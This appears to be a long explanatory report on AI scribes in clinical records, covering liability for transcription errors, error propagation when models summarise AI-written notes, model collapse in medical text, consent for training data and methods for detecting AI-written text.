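The Next Web describes more cases from the same warning. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", so the patient was told they had nerve damage. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These cases show that patients sometimes catch errors that clinicians missed, but not how often either group misses one. Healthwatch England acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. Patients are an unreliable safeguard. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used, so few would have had a reason to check for its mistakes. Spotting a misdiagnosis is also much easier for someone who works in healthcare.

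Under British data-protection law, patients who find an error have the right to ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data or add missing information, such as the daughter's remark about dizziness. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the patient can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. In the United States, privacy rules give patients a similar right to request an amendment. A provider that judges the record accurate and complete can refuse, but must let the patient add a statement of disagreement.

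In both countries, it is hard to prove what the patient said. If the woman from the kitchen says that she never claimed to have tripped, the clinic has to weigh her memory against a note that a doctor signed. The recording would settle the dispute, but the clinic or vendor may have deleted it. Deletion protects her privacy, but it also removes evidence that could show the note is wrong. Healthwatch England wants providers to tell patients how long they keep the data and whom to contact about errors. It also wants regulators to agree which body should handle problems that the provider doesn't resolve.

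### A wrong dose, from draft to harm

In an invented case set in England, a man with rheumatoid arthritis takes 15 milligrams of methotrexate once a week. The drug is safe at that dose but can be fatal if taken daily. His family doctor says, "Stay on the methotrexate, fifteen, and I'll see you in three months." She doesn't say "weekly" because they both know the schedule.

The AI scribe writes "Continue methotrexate 15 mg daily", because most tablets are daily and nothing in the audio contradicts it. The doctor reads the draft between appointments, shortens the history and signs. The practice's medication list still has the right dose. Three weeks later, the man goes into hospital with a broken hip. A junior doctor on the night shift copies the dose from the latest note and dismisses a software warning about daily methotrexate. Over the next week the man receives seven times his usual amount.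 The drug suppresses his bone marrow, and he develops a severe infection.

English law has no special rules on who is answerable for suggested text. The most useful guide is a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under a senior judge. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it as *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it, according to *AI and liability* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the final version. The Taskforce concludes that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most harms from AI. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be liable, and nobody can be liable on its behalf as an employer is for an employee.

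To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the injury. The family doctor owed him a duty. To decide whether she met the standard, English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did. She could point out that doctors in the planted-error simulation missed most of the errors. But a court can reject a common practice that makes no sense, and NHS England's letter would count against a doctor who signed a dose without checking it.

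The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the mistake. Both mistakes pass this test, because the junior doctor would probably have prescribed the right dose without the wrong note, and the wrong note would have done no damage if the junior doctor had heeded the warning. The Taskforce also describes a looser test, "material contribution", for harms that several people contributed to, when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. It might apply if the hospital had also missed that the patient's kidneys were failing, which makes methotrexate build up, and nobody could work out which error had mattered.

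The hospital is in a weaker legal position than the doctor. Hospitals have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they can't pass on to anyone else. The Taskforce thinks a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes a harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it wasn't careless in allowing the AI to be used. Here the hospital's own prescribing error makes the claim against it simpler.

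| Party | Part in the harm | What it probably faces |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Signed a dose frequency that nobody had spoken | A possible complaint to the General Medical Council; a state scheme covers the negligence claim |
| GP practice | Provided the scribe and set the length of appointments | Correcting the note and explaining what happened |
| Hospital | Prescribed from the note despite a warning | Most of the compensation, plus a legal duty to tell the patient what went wrong |
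| Scribe vendor | Its product supplied "daily" | A possible contract claim from the practice; a harder negligence claim from the patient |
| Developer of the underlying model | Supplied a general-purpose model | Usually nothing |

The last row follows the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, as reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The scribe vendor can't rely on this as easily, because a wrong dose is a foreseeable error in a tool that writes medical notes. But the doctor's signature helps the vendor, because the Taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, and a scribe that waits for a signature does relatively little on its own.

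So compensation and blame are likely to fall on different people. State-backed schemes in England cover negligence claims from NHS work, so the family doctor would probably pay nothing herself, but she may have to defend her licence. The vendor whose software supplied the word "daily" has no such licence and, if the product is an ordinary scribe, does not answer to a device regulator.

The result could differ elsewhere in Europe. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured patient claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless.

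### Should the signer carry the blame?

One argument for holding the signer responsible is that the doctor could have written the note herself, rejected the draft or corrected it, and by signing she told every later reader that the text was hers. She was also in the room, so she knew that the dose was weekly, and nobody at the vendor did. A clear rule also makes people careful and gives the patient one person to ask. Doctors have long signed letters that secretaries typed and notes that trainees wrote, and few people think the typist should answer for a wrong dose.

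The best-known name for the opposing view comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane.

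Much of this applies to AI drafts. The vendor chose the model and its defaults, and the employer bought the tool and set the schedule. The doctor's only control over the text was a quick read between patients. If the employer uses the time saved for extra appointments, she will have even less time to check. She also can't see that the AI scribe tends to write "daily" when nobody gives a frequency, because she sees only her own notes. The vendor could find this pattern by looking across thousands of notes.

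The comparison with aircraft has limits, though. The pilots had minutes to understand what was happening, while a doctor can usually take longer over a note or leave it until the end of the day. Many doctors also choose to use scribes and like them. And blame isn't misplaced if the signer didn't read the text. Elish's argument is strongest when people checked with reasonable care and still missed the error, which is probably common because omissions are hard to notice.

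The claim that the signer is best placed to check the text confuses judging a doubtful sentence with preventing it. The doctor knows the truth, so she is the best judge, but the vendor may be able to prevent the error with less work. Suppose a vendor's scribes write a million notes a year. One extra minute of checking per note would take clinicians about 16,700 hours. If the vendor could spend 1,000 hours of engineering to stop its product from stating a frequency that nobody spoke, it would prevent this kind of error in about a seventeenth of the time. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio would have to be very different for checking to take less time. However, engineering can't tell the vendor what the doctor saw and didn't say aloud.

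Strict rules for signers may also sometimes discourage careful review. The Taskforce suggests that, in defamation law, someone who manually reviews an AI's output before publication is more likely to count as its publisher, and so to be liable for a false and damaging statement. This should rarely affect a doctor or social worker, because English law usually protects honest statements made as part of someone's duties. But if the law is meant to encourage people to check AI text, it shouldn't increase their legal risk when they do.

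### Proposals for sharing liability

Most people who answered the call for evidence from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare want the law to change. The commission's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* reports that 75% of patients and members of the public called existing liability law unfit for AI in healthcare, as did about half of health professionals and healthcare providers. Among industry respondents, 62% thought the law only had gaps, and 14% thought it sufficient. The more than 760 people and organisations that responded chose to take part, and the question covered all healthcare AI, not just scribes. Still, their views closely match their interests, because vendors have the most to lose from a change.

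In September 2026 the Commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, providers and professionals each have distinct duties. According to HTN, the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to set out which risk controls each side must supply, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight" once a tool is in use. It also wants patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes another proposal, under which new AI models, like learner drivers, would work under close supervision before getting full authorisation. The government promised a formal response.

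The National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy's *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) includes a proposal for a "liability sandbox", named after the sandboxes in which regulators let companies test new products under supervision. The supervised start applies to medical devices, so it would miss most AI scribes unless the law changes. Contracts can move costs between a hospital and a vendor, but they don't bind a professional regulator or help a patient who isn't a party to them.

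Tim Cooper, a family doctor and clinical director at the scribe maker Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Training probably does help, and NHS England already expects it. But it costs vendors less than any other remedy, and it leaves the whole duty with the signer. The MHRA tells device manufacturers to reduce a risk through design before they resort to warnings, and the same order makes sense for scribes that aren't devices.

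Liability could instead depend on the kind of error. The vendor would be liable for content that has no basis in the audio, such as an added "daily" or an examination recorded for a phone call. The signer would be liable for judgements and for facts that only someone in the room could know. The employer would be liable for schedules that leave no time to check the text. A vendor would object that a doctor who reads the note can correct invented content. A court could reduce the vendor's share of the liability for that reason without removing it.

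Sorting errors this way requires the transcript and the first draft. Without them, nobody can show whether the model or the doctor wrote "daily". California has made police forces keep the draft, while in Dumfries and Galloway the vendor deletes social workers' transcripts within 90 days. A patient in England generally has three years from learning of an injury to bring a negligence claim, so a 90-day rule would remove most of the evidence before the claim began.

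## What happens when AI-written records feed other AI systems?

An error that the signer misses stays in the record, where other software may use it. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) list the hospital systems that draw on clinicians' notes, including quality dashboards, models that estimate patients' risks and new AI tools. They found few studies of how AI drafting affects any of these systems, although AI scribes at one large American medical group wrote more than 2.5 million notes within a year.

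Another model may read AI-written text in a record while doing a task, such as summarising a patient's stay, or a developer may train a new model on a large collection of records that includes such text. A mistake in reading affects one patient, while a mistake learned in training can affect everyone whose clinician uses the new model. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from hospital notes, and nobody seems to have run similar tests on police reports or social-work files.

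### When a model summarises AI-written notes

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied how models read patient records, using 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records. The records are older than language models, which let the researchers control exactly how much AI text each one contained. Models read each patient's notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital, and the researchers compared the result with the doctor's version.

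One experiment inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the record, so that the added text made up 5% to 50% of the total. A longer record might be harder to summarise whoever wrote it, so for comparison the experiment also inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate in the same places.

Copied text and boilerplate made little difference, but AI summaries made the output slightly worse. When half the record was inserted text, an AI judge rated the output's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. Word overlap with the doctor's summary fell for all seven models that read the records. The effect was about half as large as the variation between runs of the same model.

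The results depended on which facts the AI summaries contained, rather than on their wording. When a model reworded the copied notes without changing their content, the results stayed about the same. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the final summary had about four more claims than with copied notes, and a smaller share of its claims matched the doctor's version, though hardly any more of them contradicted it. One likely reason is that a summary repeats certain facts and puts them in a prominent place, so the next model includes them too. The output is then mostly true but contains things the doctor would have left out.

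### How an unconfirmed diagnosis gets passed on

The same team also tested what happens when an AI tool makes a "diagnostic overcall", meaning it records a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support. For example, a patient may keep asking whether a cancer has come back, so the doctor notes that this is unlikely. A model might then list a recurrence as something the doctors are considering.

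For each admission, the researchers picked a diagnosis that was absent from the record. A model reworded one passage, then added the diagnosis to it as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model, the reader, summarised the record with and without the addition. Since both versions contained the reworded passage, any consistent difference came from the added diagnosis. The propagation rate is the share of admissions in which the diagnosis appeared in the summary only when the researchers had added it:

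π = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*(*x*ᵢ⁺) × [1 − *m*(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of admissions, *x*ᵢ⁺ is the record of admission *i* with the added diagnosis, and *x*ᵢ is the matching record without it. *m* is 1 if the summary mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the woman who fell in her kitchen is one of 200 patients, and the added diagnosis is "possible seizure". If 54 summaries of the altered records mention the diagnosis, but the summaries of the matching records also mention it for four of those patients, the rate is 50/200, or 25%.

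The main reader's rate was 24.6% when the added diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it rarely does, though the difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other readers ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. When a different model wrote the overcalls, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, perhaps because that model typically added five or six words instead of 16.

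The readers nearly always kept the uncertainty, and at most 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed. But an unconfirmed diagnosis can still lead to tests. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were overcalls, while most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had passed into the summary, and the doctor thought five of those were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with cases where the diagnosis had spread, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

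Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. They compare the whole summary with the doctor's version or give it one overall rating, and an extra phrase such as "possible seizure" barely changes either. Two of 70 comparisons between summaries with and without the added diagnosis showed a significant difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings also passed on the most overcalls. A model that summarises a record faithfully will tend to repeat the record's mistakes. Better summarising models may therefore not solve the problem unless they can also check the note against the original conversation.

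The experiment covered only one round of reading, whereas software may summarise a real patient's record many times. If each of four summaries independently had a 24.6% chance of including the false diagnosis, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.754⁴, or 68%. The true figure is probably lower, because summaries of the same patient are not independent. But each summary that includes the diagnosis gives the next model another place to find it. Copied notes have long spread mistakes in a similar way, but Togunwa and Platt suggest that AI errors may be harder to notice because they are more uniform.

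### Model collapse

When developers train each new model on the previous model's output, variety and accuracy tend to fall. Shumailov and colleagues named this effect model collapse in 2023 and published their work in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's error. The later models also began producing text that the first model would never have written.

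Rare things disappear first, partly by chance. Suppose one radiology report in 1,000 mentions a certain kind of fracture, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 reports. The chance that none of them mentions the fracture is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a new model trained only on those reports has no examples of the fracture to learn from, and neither does any later model trained only on the new model's reports.

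In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (January 2026), He, Xiang and colleagues tested this on medical text. Their largest experiment started with 216,307 chest X-ray reports written by radiologists. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on these reports and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the synthetic reports, and repeated this step until they had five generations of models. Nobody corrected the reports between generations.

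The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. In the researchers' sample, the last generation never mentioned a mass, nodule or fracture, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The reports' conclusions also became much more uniform in length.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, at first seemed to behave differently. When the researchers trained it in the same way on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. But many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the notes were getting richer.

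### Real X-rays, synthetic reports

Unlike these text generators, a scribe works from a real conversation. One of He and colleagues' experiments comes closer to this, in which they trained a system to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Every generation saw the real images, and only the reports came from the previous generation.

The real images didn't prevent the collapse. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9% by the last generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings when the X-ray showed a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. This is probably because when the training data pair many different X-rays with nearly the same report, the model learns to write reports that hardly depend on the image. By the same logic, a scribe trained on real recordings could still write worse notes if an earlier scribe wrote the notes paired with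 them.

The exact figures are uncertain because some of them conflict. In one analysis, the system's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but in another, the share of X-rays it reported as showing a collapsed lung rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The last generation also called about 95% of the X-rays normal, and that figure and the 95.2% can't both be right. Perhaps the software counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as reports of a collapsed lung.

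The starting models were also weak. In a separate experiment, two physicians edited discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They rewrote 57% of the text when the model had trained on real summaries, and about 88% in the last two generations. Doctors using a commercial scribe at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words, though the measures differ. Hospitals probably wouldn't adopt a tool as poor as the experiment's first generation, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its speed.

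### Do archives replace old notes or add to them?

In some experiments, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Researchers call this design "replace" and the alternative, in which developers keep all the earlier data, "accumulate". The main objection to the replace design is that old records remain in use, as when a hospital keeps its existing notes after buying an AI scribe. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the design highly unrealistic for models trained on the web, because earlier web data isn't deleted after each training run.

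In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, error on the original kind of story rose with every round. When the output was added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Using more synthetic stories without the originals slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

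They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round of synthetic data adds some error. Under replacement these errors add up in full, so after *n* rounds the total is *n* times the original error. Under accumulation, round *i* supplies only one *i*th of the training data and adds 1/*i*² as much:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

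The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

But a limit on average error doesn't protect rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces. Even when generated images were added to the real ones instead of replacing them, the model kept broad differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on the web to lose some rare material but not to collapse catastrophically. They say it is unclear how much will be lost.

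The fall notes illustrate why accumulation slows this loss without preventing it. Suppose doctors record a trip in 70% of their notes about a certain kind of fall, an unclear cause in 20% and a possible loss of consciousness in 10%. A model learns these shares exactly, but it writes with a common setting that favours likely wording, which squares each share and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It writes as many notes as the doctors did, and the process repeats with a new model. The table gives the share of notes in each model's training data that mention a possible loss of consciousness.

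| Training data for | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (doctors' notes only) | 10% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Model 3 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Model 4 | almost 0% | 3.2% |

This invented example leaves out two things that would help: doctors would still write some notes themselves, and a scribe would hear what each patient said.

Theoretical results on how much real data is enough seem to contradict each other because they use different standards. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, judged by whether a model gets worse without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be harmful, judged by whether a model keeps improving as its training data grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers can look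 at the same result and disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

He and colleagues tested training models on mixtures of real and AI-written radiology reports. They measured perplexity, which is 1 if a model predicts every word perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. The first model scored about 5.4 on real reports. After four more generations of models trained with no real data, the score was 211.5. With 25% real data in each generation it was 8.2, and with 75% it was 6.2.

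Mixing did less to preserve variety. With 25% real data, the last generation's reports contained only 43 different words. A filter that kept the synthetic reports most like real ones, and favoured unusual reports among the real ones, raised this to 93, which is still very few. Using five times as much synthetic text made the predictions worse. The researchers suggest that at least half to three-quarters of the training data may need to be real, but they tested only a few proportions on small models.

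### An archive after five years of scribes

The notes a developer uses determine whether a hospital's archive works more like replacement or accumulation. Suppose a hospital group has ten million human-written notes and adds one million notes a year. It introduces an AI scribe that drafts 20% of new notes in the first year, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% from then on.

| Years since the scribe arrived | AI-drafted share of whole archive | AI-drafted share of last three years' notes |
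|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 40% |
| 4 | 14% | 60% |
| 5 | 19% | 73% |
| 10 | 34% | 80% |

After five years, a developer who trains on the whole archive would be using mostly human-written notes. But treatments and record templates change, so a developer may prefer recent notes, nearly three-quarters of which would be AI-drafted. That is close to the mixture with 25% real data in the radiology experiment.

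Clinicians edit the drafts, so the share of words that come from the model is lower. If they kept 78% of the drafted text, as non-physicians did in the American pilot, the model's words would make up about 15% of the whole archive and 57% of the last three years' notes. The shares would be smaller if clinicians added text. Their edits also put real information back into the record, which nobody did in the radiology experiment, but some of the drafts' errors would remain.

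Most AI text in today's archives has probably been through a model only once or twice, but even a single pass can lose details. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes, then trained prediction software on either the originals or the rewritten versions. Software trained on the rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions about as well as software trained on the originals. But it scored 4% to 10% lower at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on small details. One model kept only 31% of the facts when it rewrote very long notes. Rewritten notes were still useful as a supplement to real ones, because adding them helped the software learn rare codes.

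Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes that hospitals keep protected archives of signed records written without generative AI, and mark AI-assisted entries so that developers can filter them out. Shih acknowledges that the harm to patients is still speculative, and that the archives would be smaller and would preserve the biases of older notes. As AI scribes spread, new human-written notes would also come increasingly from clinicians who avoid scribes and from visits where scribes work badly, so those notes would become less representative of ordinary care.

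Even notes that doctors type themselves may show a model's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 53% of sets of faces to be more sad than happy, when the true share was half. An AI trained on their answers judged 65% to be more sad. Among new participants who worked with that AI, the share rose from about 50% to 56% in their own first judgements. A doctor who has read thousands of a model's drafts might also pick up its habits, though nobody appears to have tested this.

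### Clinicians' corrections as training data

The collections that scribe companies hold are the furthest from a mixed archive, because the company's scribe drafted every note in them. But they also show what clinicians changed in the drafts before signing, and these edits seem like ideal training data because each one is an expert's correction of the model's work.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found a problem with training models on notes that clinicians have edited. The team, which includes staff of the scribe company Abridge, analysed 30,000 de-identified visits from a commercial scribe between 2023 and 2026. In more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something that the model's input didn't support. These additions may well be true. The hand surgeons at Irvine, for example, added finger measurements that nobody had spoken aloud. But a model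 trained on such notes learns to write measurements whether or not its input contains any.

The researchers couldn't publish the real edits, so they tested this on MIMIC-III. GPT-5.5 edited model-written hospital summaries to match what the doctors had actually written, and the researchers trained three small models on the results. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less accurate. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the edits that the patient's earlier notes didn't support before training, the models kept much of the gain in similarity to the doctors' summaries and stayed about as accurate as before.

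Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged that the untrained model stuck to the notes better than the model trained on raw edits. They judged the model trained on filtered edits to be at least as good as the untrained one in nine.

A stricter filter also reversed edits that seemed to express a clinician's personal style. This could make notes more alike, because the next model would learn only the corrections that clinicians have in common. The filter's labels for these edits matched experts' judgments only 52% of the time, so it may also discard useful corrections. Two of the three models were most faithful to the notes with the stricter filter, but matched the doctors' content better without it.

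### Who trains on records, and with whose consent?

Hospitals already use their archives this way, as with the Freiburg discharge letters and the Ontario therapists' notes. Vendors do so on a larger scale. DAX Copilot, a widely used scribe, was trained on over 10 million encounters, according to its product page as cited in *The new narrative medicine*. Abridge (2026) announced in June that it was working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a model built for clinical conversations. Fortune (2026) described the model as distinct from a general language model adapted for medicine, but Fierce Healthcare's *Nvidia, Abridge collaborate to develop healthcare-specific AI model* reported that it builds on Nvidia's Nemotron family of open models. The article also reported that the companies would use de-identified data at every stage of training.

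Recordings of conversations have one advantage over notes as training data, because people spoke the words. A developer who trains on recordings avoids much of the risk of collapse, as long as the notes paired with them are reliable. But recordings are among the most private data a clinic holds, and the usual way to protect patients is to delete the recordings.

In the United States, a vendor can train on identifiable health data if patients authorise it, according to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on health law. It can also use de-identified data, for which the federal privacy law HIPAA requires no permission. But the law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that it has seen contracts that let the vendor train on identifiable data without proper authorisation.

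Removing names doesn't fully separate a record from the person. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* cites research finding that the medical details can still link a record to a patient. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a class action over de-identified records that a university hospital had shared with Google, a former patient claimed that the company could identify patients by combining the records with other data. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he had not shown a concrete injury.

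Patients may have trouble finding out what happens to their data, even if they ask the clinic. Vendors may use data from a visit to improve their software without telling the patient, according to KFF Health News. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* doesn't cover the patient data that hospitals store with the company. Abridge's contract with each hospital governs that data, and the policy refers patients to their provider's privacy notice.

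Few patients refuse to let a scribe record them. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a refusal rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente in California, where clinics used standard signs or spoken explanations. It also notes that many clinicians elsewhere were unsure what consent the law required. Agreeing to be recorded so that a doctor can write a note is different from agreeing to let a company use the recording to build a product. A clinic could ask for the two kinds of consent separately to find out whether patients see a difference.

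## Can AI influence on a record be detected?

How well anyone can detect AI influence on a record depends mostly on what the software kept. If the first draft survives, a reviewer can compare it with the signed text. A usage log shows that someone used a tool and when, but not what the tool wrote. If only the record survives, the evidence is statistical, and it is much stronger for thousands of notes than for one. Developers need to identify notes containing model-written text to keep that text out of training sets. A defence lawyer may want to know which sentences of a police report came from the officer, and a hospital may want to know whether a department's notes have changed since it bought an AI scribe.

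### Comparing the draft with the signed text

The Irvine studies of clinical notes relied on saved drafts. Guo and colleagues compared each draft with the signed version using Myers diff, an algorithm that programmers use to compare versions of a file. The software splits both texts into words and lines up as many shared words as it can in the same order. It counts unmatched words in the signed version as insertions and those in the draft as deletions. Where new words take the place of deleted ones, it counts a replacement.

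Suppose the scribe's draft for the woman who fell in her kitchen reads "Fall at home after tripping on kitchen mat, denies fainting," but the doctor signs "Fall at home possibly after tripping on mat, cannot recall falling."

| Draft | Signed note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall at home | Fall at home | Kept |
| | possibly | Insertion |
| after tripping on | after tripping on | Kept |
| kitchen | | Deletion |
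| mat | mat | Kept |
| denies fainting | cannot recall falling | Replacement |

The doctor kept seven of the model's ten draft words, or 70%. Those seven words make up 64% of the eleven words in the signed record. A hospital comparing two products should check which percentage each vendor is quoting.

Neither percentage reflects how much an edit changes the meaning. Inserting "possibly" turns a stated cause into a guess, while deleting "kitchen" changes almost nothing, yet each counts as one edit. Guo and colleagues found 1,804 edits in 314 note sections (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions). Even with both texts in front of them, the coders agreed only moderately on what the edits did, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

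Surviving words are also an imperfect measure of influence. Some might have appeared without the draft, since any doctor might have written "Fall at home" and "mat" was the patient's own word. A doctor can reword every sentence but keep the facts the model selected, and the comparison would then show heavy editing even though the draft shaped the note. To separate these effects, a hospital would need notes that the same doctors wrote without a draft, ideally for randomly chosen visits.

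This method also requires someone to keep the draft, as California now requires of its police forces. Few other rules do.

### What a usage log adds

A basic log lists the user, the time and the tool. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose a design for radiology software whose log would also record the model version, the template version and the radiologist's edits. They have not tested the design on patients.

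Recording the model version helps when someone later finds a fault. Suppose a vendor discovers that one release of its scribe wrote "daily" whenever a doctor gave no frequency for a drug. A hospital that logged versions could list every note made with that release and check the doses. A hospital that didn't would have to check every note the scribe had drafted around the time that release was in use.

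Timestamps can show that a review was too short. Reading 300 words at an ordinary pace takes over a minute, so a doctor who signed a 300-word draft 12 seconds after it appeared didn't read it all. A long gap is much weaker evidence about the doctor's review, because the doctor may have been with another patient.

A record can contain AI text even if the log is empty. An employer's log probably wouldn't include the use of a chatbot on someone's own phone, and some respondents to the Social Work England survey had used generative AI without their employer directing them to.

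### Can readers tell?

Experienced readers are poor at recognising AI text in records. In *Transforming healthcare documentation*, family doctors judged 50 discharge summaries, half by ChatGPT and half by junior doctors. They identified 13 of the 25 AI summaries and wrongly attributed eight of the junior doctors' summaries to AI. They would have accepted all 25 AI summaries in their own practice, and 23 of the 25 written by junior doctors. The police supervisors who rated reports from the Manchester trial couldn't tell which ones involved AI either.

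Replies to patients gave a similar result. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which participants correctly identified 73% of the messages written by GPT-3.5 but only half of those written by doctors. People who are quicker to suspect AI will detect more of it, but they will also wrongly accuse more colleagues of using it.

Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether AI wrote a text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Those who were told the right answer after each pair improved, and their confidence became more realistic.

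That suggests a hospital could train its auditors on notes whose origin it knows. But the Czech participants compared pure human text with pure AI text, and signed records often mix the two. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* included lightly edited, heavily edited and bullet-point-based AI texts alongside pure ones, and its human raters classified only 19% of the texts correctly.

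### Classifiers that judge one document

A classifier is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others need no examples and use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, because models tend to choose likely words.

Clinical and legal text weakens that signal, since its jargon is unfamiliar to a general model whoever wrote it. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, tried to fix this by training a copy of a general model on medical and legal answers from a stronger model. Their score for a text is a ratio:

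score = *H* / *C*

*H* measures how uncertain the specially trained copy is about each next word, and *C* measures how much the original model and the copy disagree. AI text should have a low *H* and a high *C*, which gives it a low score. On hospital notes, AI text scored 0.13 on average and human text scored 0.31.

The test of DivScore used 1,000 real hospital notes, each paired with an AI counterpart, and a threshold set so that at most one human note in 1,000 would be flagged as AI-written. DivScore caught at least 90% of the AI notes from each of four models. Binoculars, a leading earlier detector, caught 68% of the notes by GPT-4o but only 8% of those by DeepSeek-R1. So a detector's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text, and the person checking may not know which model that was.

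Both detectors missed most of the GPT-4o notes after software paraphrased them. DivScore caught 12.8% and Binoculars 11.3%. On Australian laws and court documents, paraphrasing cut DivScore's detection rate from 69.6% to 3.4%. A doctor's edits are usually lighter than a full paraphrase, but they also replace some of the model's words. The benchmark includes no AI drafts edited by clinicians, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

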